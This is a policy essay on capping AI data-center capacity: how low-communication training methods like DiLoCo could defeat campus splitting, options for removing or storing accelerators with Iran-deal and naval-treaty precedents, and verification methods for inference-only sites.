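The best-known method of low-communication training is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind developed. Each site, called a learner, starts with the same model and trains its copy for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then reports how far its parameters have moved. The system averages these changes over all M learners:

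Δ = (1/M) × Σ (old parameters − learner's new parameters).

A second optimizer treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, and the learners continue from there. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments at different times while training continues, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once.

In the newest version, the learners no longer wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) tested it with eight learners that synchronized each fragment every 24 steps. At 9 billion parameters, the resulting model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for conventional training. In a simulation with a model of 5 billion parameters at eight data centers, conventional training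 needed 198 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. The new method, with its updates compressed to four bits per value, needed 0.84 gigabits a second, about 236 times less.

The same team also tested the method over a real network, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization, although the conventional run lacked the specially allocated bandwidth that an operator would arrange for a serious effort.

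Some features of the method would make splitting a campus especially ineffective. The learners share no accelerators and normally communicate only with a central synchronizer, so controlling each hall separately would be no technical obstacle to training across them. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, so inspectors who counted accelerators would miss it. Training continues if a learner drops out, so disconnecting one hall for an inspection wouldn't stop a run in the other nine. The learners can also use different generations of chips.

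Tests also suggest limits to joint training. In a model with 2 billion parameters, compressing the updates to four bits per value raised the validation loss, a measure of error on unseen data, by 0.09%, while compressing them to two bits raised it by 32%. The same model did about equally well with two to eight learners and slightly worse with sixteen, although Douillard and colleagues expect this decline to be smaller in larger models. The example's ten halls are close to the range that works well, but a lower cap would divide the campus into more halls and might make joint training harder.

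Other groups have reported larger losses. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a DiLoCo-based run on three supercomputers that synchronized every 1,000 steps. Communication added 6% overhead, but the model reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for centralized training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The paper calls the present value of cross-site training "operational rather than competitive". It tested only one small model, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

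That result makes the occasional high-speed period less worrying. Halls that exchanged updates only during these periods would do so every 48 hours, or about every 28,000 steps at Llama's pace. This is far less often than on the three supercomputers, where quality had already suffered. The rule should still allow only supervised transfers during these periods, since a hall could use one to send out a finished model.

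Much of the other work aims to reduce traffic further. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's synchronization as still "bandwidth-heavy" and replaces exact agreement between sites with approximate agreement. It was tested on models of up to about a billion parameters. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy et al., 2026) removes the central exchange and has each site send a small part of its parameters to several others. The paper reports better quality with less traffic than the decentralized methods used for comparison.

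Researchers have also adapted other ways of dividing the work. *CrossPipe* (2025) found pipeline parallelism the most feasible way to train across data centers. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combined compressed pipeline parallelism with infrequent, sparse updates at a modest penalty, in models of 178 million to 1 billion parameters. This gives some support to Scher and Thiergart's assumption that different savings can add to one another. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) applied compression to context parallelism, in which each chip handles part of a long text. An 800-million-parameter model trained almost as fast over links of 300 megabits a second as over links of 100 gigabits. Without compression, training over the 300-megabit links was more than 20 times slower.

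A different weakness comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. Producing the attempts is inference, which a different hall can do. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system with training chips in one data center and inference chips in another. Each inference chip waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters in a 68-second training step, and better scheduling of the transfers removed most of the wait. On a split campus, nine halls could generate text for a model that trains in the tenth, and that text would look much like ordinary answers to users. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar problem with synthetic training data. A bandwidth limit could slow the delivery of new parameters to the nine halls but would do little to stop the text they send back.

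### Linked campuses

Companies have begun to train models across sites for commercial reasons. Microsoft links its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to do this, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company expects the network to finish some jobs in weeks instead of several months.

Distance is therefore weak protection. If sites in Wisconsin and Georgia can share a training job, so can halls a few hundred meters apart, unless the links between them are slow. The partition also has to cover the lines leaving the campus, because two halls could otherwise connect through a third site.

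But Microsoft installed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network, which increased its total fiber mileage by more than 25% in one year. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its Azure cloud business, explains that one slow part of an ordinary training job leaves all the other GPUs waiting. A company that could train equally well over a few gigabits a second would have had less reason to build such a network, so the investment suggests that bandwidth is still valuable at the largest scale. The evidence is weak, because the fiber also carries other work. Microsoft has not said in either of its accounts how fast the link between the two sites is, or how much efficiency a joint run loses.

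Even dedicated links between sites can slow training. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* notes that lost packets directly lengthen each training step. An operator with only a throttled line could absorb fewer such losses, though a method like Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to tolerate delays.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns more generally that spreading training over small sites can weaken rules based on cluster size, and that regulators will need countermeasures.

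### Limits that still bind

The table combines these figures to show how fast ten halls on the example campus could train together, compared with one hall alone, under three possible limits per hall. "No gain" means a single hall would be at least as fast. The calculation uses Llama's size and step length and assumes communication overlaps with computing. The columns differ in how much the training method reduces traffic. Douillard and colleagues simulated the 236-fold reduction, and Scher and Thiergart assumed the 10,000-fold reduction.

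| Limit per hall | Conventional training (1,050 Gb/s) | Reduced 236 times (4.4 Gb/s) | Reduced 10,000 times (105 Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 Mb/s each way, enough for all input text | No gain | 1.2 times one hall | 10 times |
| 106 Mb/s outgoing, enough for all output text | No gain | No gain | 10 times |
| 6 Mb/s outgoing, with text compressed to one bit per token | No gain | No gain | No gain |

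Any of these limits would defeat conventional data-parallel training and remove nearly all the benefit of the method Google's researchers have tested at up to 12 billion parameters. If a 10,000-fold reduction in communication works for large models, only the tightest limit would still be effective, and under it the operator would have to compress all the text leaving the hall. At 6 megabits a second, exporting a finished model of Llama's size would take about 12 days, so the operator would have to ask inspectors to supervise a faster transfer.

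The effect of the limits also depends on how long each step takes. A hall is about six times as large as the cluster behind the Llama figures, so with the same amount of data per step it would finish each step in about one second. The traffic would then be six times as high, and the limits would be more restrictive. An operator could avoid this by processing more data in each step or synchronizing less often, with some risk to model quality.

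The estimates for inference could be too low. A smaller model handles more tokens per chip, so a hall serving a model a tenth the size of Llama might need roughly ten times the bandwidth, or about 5 gigabits a second for input. That would be enough for the joint training method in the middle column. Serving images and video would take even more bandwidth. Regulators would have to set each hall's bandwidth limit according to the services it declares and update the limit when those services change.

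Splitting therefore works well against an operator who wants to keep using today's standard methods, but its effect is less certain against one willing to redesign a training run around the partition. It should not replace the monitoring described in the previous section. Limits on outgoing data and job inspections in each hall would support each other, since a run designed for slow links still has to train on thousands of accelerators, which inspectors could detect.

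Researchers could settle much of the uncertainty by training a model of at least 100 billion parameters with about ten learners, each restricted to around 100 megabits a second, and comparing it with a model that one learner trained alone for the same length of time. Most published tests instead use a baseline of centralized training with the same total computation. They measure how much efficiency is lost to slow links, but the effectiveness of a facility cap depends on whether ten halls together can still train faster than one. If ten halls were no faster, even when the researchers were free to choose their methods, a limit of 106 megabits a second would be fairly safe. If they were close to ten times as fast, splitting a campus would provide little delay without the tightest limit.

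Operators could provide the other missing figures at little cost. Regulators would need to know how much data enters and leaves a busy inference hall, measured separately for text, images and video. They would also need a trial on a real partitioned hall, in which a hired team tried to move data out through hidden radios, maintenance equipment or the management network. If the team could move 100 megabits a second undetected, it would have enough bandwidth for the most efficient method in the table, whatever the official limit was.

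## The case for removing accelerators

Removing accelerators is the only one of the five options that brings the whole campus under the cap. It also avoids the main weakness of splitting, because accelerators that are destroyed or stored in a sealed warehouse can't be used for training, however much low-communication methods improve.

Removing accelerators would also leave inspectors with less to do. At the example campus, they would need to confirm that 100,000 H100-equivalents are present and that no more have arrived, instead of working out what a million are running. They can count hardware without seeing the operator's code, models or job logs, so owners have less reason to object over commercial secrecy. Other governments could make a rough check from a distance, because a site that has lost nine-tenths of its accelerators should give off far less heat. Scher and colleagues include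 thermal imaging among the methods countries could use to verify compliance.

The count must be more accurate if the law also sets a low FLOP limit. Suppose the owner secretly kept 0.1% of the hardware it was supposed to give up, or 900 H100-equivalents. At the utilization assumed for the campus, this hardware could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month but would need about nine years for 10²⁶. A count that is 99.9% accurate would be good enough for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not for the limit of 10²⁴ in the Scher draft.

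The drawback is that the campus keeps only a tenth of its computing capacity. Whether the public loses the other nine-tenths depends on where the hardware goes.

### Taking out 5,000 racks

The owner of the example campus would have to remove 900,000 H100-equivalents, or about 360,000 Blackwell accelerators in 5,000 racks. The closest published rules for such a removal are in Article V of the Scher draft. They cover any movement or disposal of AI chips, so applying them to a forced downsizing is an inference.

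The work would begin with an inventory, in which inspectors compare the serial numbers in the owner's register with those on the hardware in the racks. Cold plates cover the chips in a liquid-cooled rack, so inspectors would probably read most of the numbers electronically and open a random sample of trays to check that the readings are genuine. They should also compare the register with the seller's delivery records, because a register that omitted some chips from the start could still match the racks.

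Before moving any chips, the owner must give notice and wait for approval from the coalition's technical body. Inspectors may watch the transfer, and the technical body may require chain-of-custody records, which show who held each item at each stage. If the chips cross a border, the sending and receiving countries must coordinate with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. In a safety or security emergency, an owner can move chips without prior notice or approval, but must report the move as soon as practicable. Numbered seals on the racks would let inspectors at the destination see whether anyone had opened the racks on the way.

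Article V counts broken, surplus and retired chips as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could write off 900,000 H100-equivalents as scrap and keep them. If a facility cap used the same rule, accelerators stored on the campus would count toward the limit. To allow storage on site, lawmakers would have to apply the cap only to installed accelerators and define "installed" by a physical test, such as a connection to power.

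### Four destinations

| Destination | Procedure after the inventory | Main cost to the owner | How the capacity could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage on site | Racks go to a hall without power, which inspectors seal and watch by camera | Idle hardware | The owner breaks the seals and reinstalls the racks |
| Another party's custody | Racks travel under seal, and the custodian signs for them and controls access | Idle hardware, transport and warehousing | The custodian returns the racks, or someone seizes them |
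| Sites below the cap | Racks travel under seal, and the receiving sites register and install them | Nine more sites of about 100 MW each | The accelerators stay in use, and the sites might train together |
| Witnessed destruction | Inspectors watch an approved method, and a certificate goes to the technical body | The hardware itself | Only new accelerators can replace it |

Storing the removed accelerators on site is the cheapest option and the easiest to reverse. The owner still owns them and can use them as spares. The Iran nuclear deal, discussed below, has a useful rule under which a stored machine may leave storage only to replace a failed one of the same type, after inspectors have confirmed the failure.

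Storage also gives engineers time to add monitoring equipment. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think researchers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Engineers could install it on stored accelerators without interrupting any service, and a government might then allow some of those accelerators back into use. The weakness of on-site storage is that the power, cooling and network for a forbidden run are a few hundred meters away.

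Putting the accelerators in another party's custody makes it harder for the owner to get them back. A government warehouse may be enough if the cap is meant to restrain a company, but if it is meant to restrain a government, the custodian has to be somewhere that government can't seize the accelerators, probably in another country. The custodian would then hold 900,000 H100-equivalents that it could install for itself. Storing the network switches and power units in a separate place would slow the custodian down, but it could buy replacement switches more easily than 360,000 accelerators.

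Moving the accelerators to smaller sites keeps them in use. Those from the example campus would fill nine more sites at the cap, each needing about as much power as one building at Abilene. Abilene's eight buildings took about two and a half years to build, and accelerators last only a few years, so racks stored until new sites were ready could lose much of their useful life. An owner with spare power at existing small sites could move them sooner.

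But moving accelerators to other sites leaves total computing capacity unchanged. Ten sites training together raise the same problem as ten halls on one campus, so limits on outgoing data would have to apply at the new sites too. The Scher draft also favors consolidating chips, and its technical body would have grounds to refuse a transfer that spread them over too many sites.

Witnessed destruction is the only one of the four options that removes the capacity permanently. Article V forbids owners to destroy chips without oversight, because they could claim to have destroyed chips that they had actually diverted. It also bans salvaging and reselling components without permission. The draft leaves the list of approved methods to an annex that nobody has yet written. Governments have supervised destruction on a large scale before. According to Scher and colleagues, members of the Chemical Weapons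 Convention declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

Destroying the 900,000 H100-equivalents would mean losing hardware worth about $28 billion new at the draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, although newer accelerators cost less for the same computing power. Destruction is also poorly suited to a cap that lawmakers might later raise. It makes the most sense where a government expects the other side to break the agreement and wants the delay to last.

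### The Iran nuclear deal

The closest precedent for removal and storage is the 2015 agreement between Iran, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. Iran had thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising the proportion of the isotope uranium-235. The same centrifuges can produce slightly enriched uranium for a power reactor or highly enriched uranium for a bomb, much as the same accelerators can serve a model or train one.

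The full text of the Iran nuclear deal is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). Under its terms, the deal sets no precedent for other countries, but it is useful here as a practical example. It limited Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, to 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. It also limited enrichment to 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors, for 15 years. Another 1,044 centrifuges could stay at a smaller underground plant, Fordow. Iran had more than 19,000 installed before the cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*, so it had to remove about two-thirds of them, whereas the example campus would have to remove nine-tenths of its accelerators.

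Iran moved the surplus centrifuges to Hall B at Natanz, along with pipework and electrical equipment, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the store continuously. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reports that the work began after October 18, 2015, and that Iran at first removed about 147 IR-1 centrifuges a day. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) could confirm each of the required steps by January 16, 2016, about three months later. At 147 racks a day, a crew would clear 5,000 racks in 34 days, though a rack is much larger than a centrifuge and has more connections.

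The deal used stronger measures on some equipment. At a pilot plant, Iran disabled one cascade (a group of centrifuges connected by pipes) by removing the rotors, filling the pipes with epoxy resin and stripping out the electrical systems. At Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, it removed the calandria, the reactor's central vessel, and filled its openings with concrete so inspectors could see that it would never work again. Iran kept the ruined vessel, and the other countries agreed to help it build a different reactor there, which would produce less plutonium.

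The Iran nuclear deal converted Fordow rather than closing it. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Fordow held about 3,000 centrifuges before the deal, and about 2,000 went to storage at Natanz. The remaining 1,044 stood in six cascades. Two were to make stable isotopes, which have medical and industrial uses, and four were to stand idle. Iran also removed the pipes that could connect those four cascades to one another, much like cutting the back-end network between halls. In the emptied wing, the deal required Iran to remove even the electrical cables, control cabinets and mounting blocks. Amano (2017), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal*, confirmed that Iran had cleared the surplus equipment from Fordow within the year allowed.

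Even stored centrifuges needed a lot of inspection. The deal provided for 15 years of continuous monitoring of them, daily access to Natanz on request, and 20 years of checks on rotor tubes and bellows, the parts needed to build new machines. Iran also agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors. The IAEA reported that its remote systems were sending 25% more images and data each day than before the deal. The claim that an absent chip needs no monitoring is therefore true only once the chip has been destroyed. A stored chip still needs a camera, but only to show that nobody has moved it.

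The IAEA counted the rotor tubes and bellows that Iran declared, but it had no way of knowing whether the declaration was complete, as Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini point out in *Implementation Day Report*. A declaration of AI chips should be easier to check, because a few companies make most of the chips and keep sales records, whereas Iran built its own centrifuges.

American negotiators wanted the limits to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Albright and colleagues estimated this breakout time at 7 to 13 months. The low figure is for a case in which Iran reinstalls its stored IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced type. On this estimate, storing those machines instead of destroying them could have removed up to half of the delay the other countries thought they had gained.

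### What came back after 2018

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. On September 7, 2019, Iran told the inspectors that it would install more advanced centrifuges at the pilot plant, according to the IAEA (2019). FDD (2019), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, reported in a memo of November 13 that Iran had by then taken advanced machines out of storage and reinstalled two cascades of 164 each. These were the same size and type as two cascades that Iran had moved to Hall B under the deal. Iran's enrichment capacity had risen 36%, from about 4,550 to 6,200 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment.

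The interval was just over two months, but it is a poor measure of how fast Iran could have gone. The two cascades were a small part of the more than 13,000 machines that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Iran had removed, and Iran was announcing its breaches one step at a time to pressure the other parties. A government in a hurry might have reinstalled far more in that time. Other machines probably also contributed to the increase in capacity.

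Iran restarted Fordow faster. On November 5, 2019, it sent a letter asking for inspectors to be there the next day. The IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* records that on November 6 they saw a cylinder of uranium gas connected to two cascades, ready to prepare them for enrichment. Those cascades had been spinning without uranium since January 2016. The same day, an Iranian spokesman said that Iran had resumed enrichment at Fordow with 696 centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces New Nuclear Violation*. Four cascades hold that many centrifuges, but the inspectors found two of the four still idle.

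A loosely drafted exception in the deal let the spinning cascades run until Iran and Russia had converted the other two to isotope production. It set no deadline, and nearly four years later the conversion was still unfinished. A law that let a hall keep its power and cooling "until conversion is complete" could have the same result. The machines Iran had left running were ready for uranium within a day of its letter, while the dismantled ones took weeks. The concrete-filled vessel at Arak could not be reused, so Iran would have needed a new one.

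### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States agreed to limits on their largest warships that were low enough that they had to scrap dozens of existing vessels instead of storing them. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name. The countries also provided inventories of their large ships, with tonnages, and promised to notify one another when they replaced one.

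Named ships are ideal for such a treaty because a navy cannot easily hide a battleship or build another in secret, and everyone knows which ship is missing. A list of serial numbers can likewise show which accelerators are missing, but 360,000 accelerators are much harder to track than a few dozen ships, and each is small enough to remove in a van.

The treaty also allowed countries to convert some of the condemned hulls into aircraft carriers. The United States made *Lexington* and *Saratoga* from two unfinished battlecruisers, and both fought in the Second World War. The exception avoided wasting the money already spent on the hulls, but it also preserved military capacity, and carriers proved more important than the negotiators probably expected. Owners of AI campuses would have similar reasons to ask for exceptions, for example to keep surplus accelerators for weather forecasting or drug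 research. These conversions would be much easier to reverse, because an accelerator can return to AI training as soon as someone loads different software, while turning a carrier back into a battlecruiser would have taken a shipyard years.

### Where accelerators differ

Accelerators lose their commercial value much faster than warships or centrifuges. After a few years in storage, the 900,000 H100-equivalents would compete with chips that do the same work with less electricity, and the owner might no longer want them back. A promise to return them later is therefore less valuable to the owner than it seems.

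Stored accelerators do not become less dangerous as quickly as they lose value. They can still perform as many operations a second as when they were sealed, and training methods keep improving. After two years of the threefold annual gains mentioned earlier, the stored hardware could do as much toward training a model of a given ability as about 8 million H100-equivalents could today. Inspectors would therefore have to remain vigilant even after the hardware had become cheap.

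Removal also creates a problem by leaving empty halls with about 900 MW of power and cooling ready for new equipment. With hardware as efficient as that planned for Shackelford, the nine halls could hold about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what the whole campus held before. Iran had to replace failed centrifuges with the same type and accept monitoring of the equipment used to make new ones. A facility cap alone puts no such limit on chip production, so an owner could obey the removal order and later refill the halls with accelerators that inspectors had never listed.

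The Iran deal also covered the uranium that the centrifuges had enriched. Iran gave up 98% of its stockpile and agreed to hold no more than 300 kg, so a breakout would have had to start almost from the beginning. The nearest equivalent at an AI campus is the models it has already trained, which fit on ordinary storage devices, are easy to copy, and would remain after every accelerator was removed. A later violation could start from one of these models and need less computation than training a new one.

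Fordow's emptied wing is the best model for dealing with the empty halls, because Iran had to remove the cables and mounting blocks as well as the centrifuges. Lawmakers could likewise require the owner of a downsized campus to take out the power distribution and coolant pipes in the nine halls and give up its right to most of the site's grid supply. The owner could sell some of this equipment or use it at smaller sites. Inspectors would then have a second, simpler number to check, the site's power capacity, since a site with equipment for only 100 MW cannot run a million H100-equivalents, regardless of what is listed in its register.

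Storing the accelerators for a short period and then making a final decision seems better than storing them indefinitely or destroying them immediately. The law could, for instance, give owners two years to find smaller sites or buyers whose sites have room under the cap. Any accelerators still in storage after that would be destroyed in front of witnesses. By then they would have lost much of their commercial value, but they could still be used for a forbidden run.

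## The case for restricting large sites to inference

An inference-only rule would let the owner of the example campus keep all of its accelerators instead of a tenth of them, as long as none are used to train models. Sites under the cap could still train models for the campus to serve, so the owner would mainly give up taking part in the next very large training run.

The argument for restricting large sites to inference is commercial. A training run costs money and earns nothing until customers use the finished model. Demand for inference is already large. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on verification, cites a figure of 480 trillion tokens a month for Google alone. Because the cap applies to every developer in the country, a domestic competitor couldn't easily take the campus's customers with a model from a larger run. A foreign competitor might, if its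 government had no cap.

The share of revenue an owner would keep is harder to estimate. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, training once dominated spending on frontier computing, but inference and continuing research now appear to take a growing share. These are shares of spending rather than revenue, and they group inference with research. An owner whose main tenant rented the campus for training would lose far more revenue than one whose campus already runs inference for the public.

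### How inference differs from training

The most useful difference between inference and training is that inference needs far less communication. A regulator could therefore remove the whole back-end network, including the links inside each hall that splitting the campus would leave in place, and put a bandwidth limiter on every rack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates from Google's traffic that a rack of about 100 H100-equivalents takes in 20 KB a second, and suggests a limit of 100 KB a second. Scher and Thiergart arrived at a similar limit from different data.

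The idea now has some experimental support. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports tests on AI accelerators in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference. It also describes a prototype by Amodo (2026) that uses network cards with their own processors to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays.

A rack that can't train jointly with other racks can still train a model alone. Each of the example's 5,500 racks has about 180 H100-equivalents, so it would need about 160 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and 44 years to perform 10²⁶. Limits on the links between racks are therefore a strong barrier to a very large training run by today's standard methods, but if training compute were capped as low as in the Scher draft, inspectors would also have to check what each rack was doing.

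The amount of memory in use is weak evidence of whether a site is training a model or running inference. A common training recipe stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps the gradient and several running records as well as the parameter itself, while inference often needs two bytes or fewer. At those rates, Llama 3.1 405B takes about 6.5 TB to train and 0.8 TB to run. But a Fairwater rack has more than 14 TB of shared memory, enough for either, and a busy inference server fills its spare memory with records of the conversations in progress. Inspectors would therefore have to establish what the memory contains.

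One way to check for hidden models is to fill the chips' memory with random-looking data that inspectors can reproduce from a short key. Inspectors then ask for random pieces of the data, and an operator that has deleted some to make room for a hidden model can't answer quickly enough. After the check, the operator reloads the declared model from an approved copy. The check has to be very thorough because a hidden model of 1 GB would occupy only 0.005% of the memory on a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each.

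The third difference is that inference leaves a model's parameters unchanged. If the operator declares which model it is running, someone else should be able to run that model on the same input and get the same output. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, would record what enters and leaves each rack. Inspectors would draw a random sample of these records, rerun the inputs on separate hardware and compare the results. Small variations in the order of calculations can change a model's output, so current prototypes tolerate a mismatch of about 1%. An operator could hide other work within that margin.

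Network taps at the edge of a site are cheap, with an upfront cost of less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026). Taps are harder to install inside the site, where racks exchange far more data, and would probably have to be added in stages. Removing the back-end network would presumably make this easier by leaving much less internal traffic to record.

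The table combines these methods with the readiness estimates in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*. One person made those estimates after about a week's work.

| Method | Difference it relies on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the back-end network | Communication | Feasible with a year's preparation |
| Limit bandwidth at each rack | Communication | Feasible with a year's preparation; early prototype exists |
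| Rerun a sample of outputs | Unchanged parameters | Probably feasible, but leaks may exceed 1% of traffic |
| Wipe and reload memory | Memory contents | Possibly impractical |
| Account for nearly all computing or memory | Resources that the declared work needs | Probably practical, but without a robust demonstration |

The essay originally concluded that current prototypes would barely slow training. A later, more optimistic note calls the last method in the table and sample reruns "probably workable" and predicts prototypes of some measures within months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps and reruns with memory wiping and physical monitoring, so the system does not depend on any single check. The power measurements described earlier could provide another check.

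A regulator could order the cabling removed and install link limiters fairly soon, but would have to wait for reliable workload reruns and memory checks. An inference-only license issued today would depend mainly on link limits, power measurements and resident inspectors.

### What Plan A would do with existing data centers

The most detailed plan that uses these methods is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends, but does not predict, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The deal covers AI chips in general, so applying it to a campus above a facility cap is an extrapolation.

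Under Plan A, existing chips would keep running under new supervision. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the plan, explains that the two governments would trace about 98.5% of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' customer records, and move them to licensed data centers. Each side could send auditors to the other's sites. Companies could train and serve models at these centers, up to a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together. Plan A as a whole is therefore more permissive than an inference-only rule. The monitoring equipment it depends on is one to two years from being ready.

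Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, say that about 99% of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could declare. They put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, or 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data center. They also list "inference-only retrofit kits" among what engineers should build and test. An owner would need such a kit to convert an existing campus, but a law could not yet require one as standard equipment.

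Kokotajlo wants data centers built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal fails, so that a renewed race would start from roughly the computing capacity that existed before the deal. By that logic, the older sites would survive. This amounts to grandfathering, although its purpose is to keep the deal from making a later race faster, not to protect the owners' investments.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if countries keep adding chips during Plan A's deal and the deal then collapses, the race that follows will be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. The plan therefore relies heavily on the threat of mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the other's new capacity. For a single campus, freezing its size would be a simpler remedy. Without a freeze, accelerators added only to serve customers would be available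 for training if the inference-only rule lapsed.

Another objection, raised in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the plan describes in detail how countries would watch and threaten each other but gives no procedure for settling disputes over what to prohibit. In one awkward case from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, where a model keeps learning while in use, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated adding more structure and would welcome a better procedure, but that openness and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

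That reply may be enough for a treaty between two governments, but not for a license. If a model learns from each conversation, its parameters or stored memory change during ordinary use, and an owner needs to know in advance whether that counts as training. A law could define inference as running a registered model whose parameters stay fixed, and require approval for anything else. Some useful products would then need approval, but inspectors could test whether a site met the definition.

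Critics also doubt that such a deal is politically possible. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's picture of world leadership to a fairy tale, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would feel weak enough to accept such intrusive inspections. A co-author of the plan replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The team that wrote the plan gives it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. A domestic rule for a few large campuses is less open to this objection because it would need no foreign auditors, but it would not restrict sites abroad.

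### Reinforcement learning

The main weakness of an inference-only rule is that inference can contribute to training through reinforcement learning, which is also a problem for a split campus. Producing and scoring a model's attempts at a task takes most of the computing in a reinforcement learning run. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that link limits might barely slow this kind of training, because a large monitored site could produce the attempts while a small hidden one updated the model. Its example assumes that 5% of a developer's capacity is hidden.

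Under a facility cap, any site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could lawfully train models, so the owner of the example campus could openly pair it with a site a tenth of its size. The campus would do most of the computation for a reinforcement learning run and still, on a literal reading, perform only inference.

Lawmakers would therefore have to regulate how the campus's output is used. They could forbid developers to use it as training data elsewhere, or count the computation that produced it toward any limit on the total size of a training run. Both rules would require records of where the output goes. Neither would catch every case, since a customer can save a model's answers and train on them later.

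A list of approved models would make it harder to use large sites for reinforcement learning, which works best when the model's attempts at tasks come from a recent version. Developers normally update the version making the attempts every few minutes, though they can probably tolerate delays of several hours. If inspectors approved new versions only once a month, most of the attempts would come from an outdated model. The list would do less to stop a developer from using a finished model to generate training data for its successor.

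It would also work only if inspectors could tell when a rack was running something else. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes three standards, any one of which would probably make such training impractical with current methods:

- inspectors can account for more than 95% of the site's computation;
- memory wipes take place every few minutes;
- sample reruns reduce the unexplained output to less than 0.01%.

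The last of these is a hundred times stricter than what current prototypes achieve. The essay's guess is that developers would need at least a year to get around any of these standards, or less if AI systems were already speeding up the research.

### Models that do AI research

AI systems can also contribute to AI development without generating training data. A model performs only inference when it writes code, designs experiments and analyzes their results. If this work leads to a more efficient training method, a site below the cap can produce a more capable model with the same hardware. The exempt campus would then have helped undermine the cap without breaking the inference-only rule.

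It is uncertain how soon this will matter. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Fist, Khan and colleagues are more cautious in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress toward automation but think it less clear how much that would accelerate AI capabilities. By their figures, AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Both fields are close to the daily work of an AI laboratory, but neither figure measures research output. The most direct figures on how much research the models lead come from the laboratories, which assess their own systems and choose what to publish.

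A limit on the share of computing used for research would address the problem more directly than a ban on training, because it classifies work by its purpose. Rodriguez and Cox describe one such limit, which the AI Futures Project would like governments to adopt soon. Companies would have to use 80% of their computing to serve customers and could use the other 20% for research and development. Rodriguez and Cox don't present this split as a term of the deal with China.

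The percentage would have to be lower at an exempt campus. In the worked example, 20% is 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the cap. If training counted as research, that share could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days. A 10% share would limit research at the campus to what the cap allows at any other site. That share would have to cover inference for AI research as well as training.

But a purpose is much harder to observe than a data rate. The same request for computer code might come from a bank or from an AI laboratory's research team, and a laboratory could send its requests through a friendly customer. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* responds to this worry by arguing that monitoring inference would make it very hard for a secret project to use the best lawful models for AI research undetected. That is plausible only if a person or program examines what users ask.

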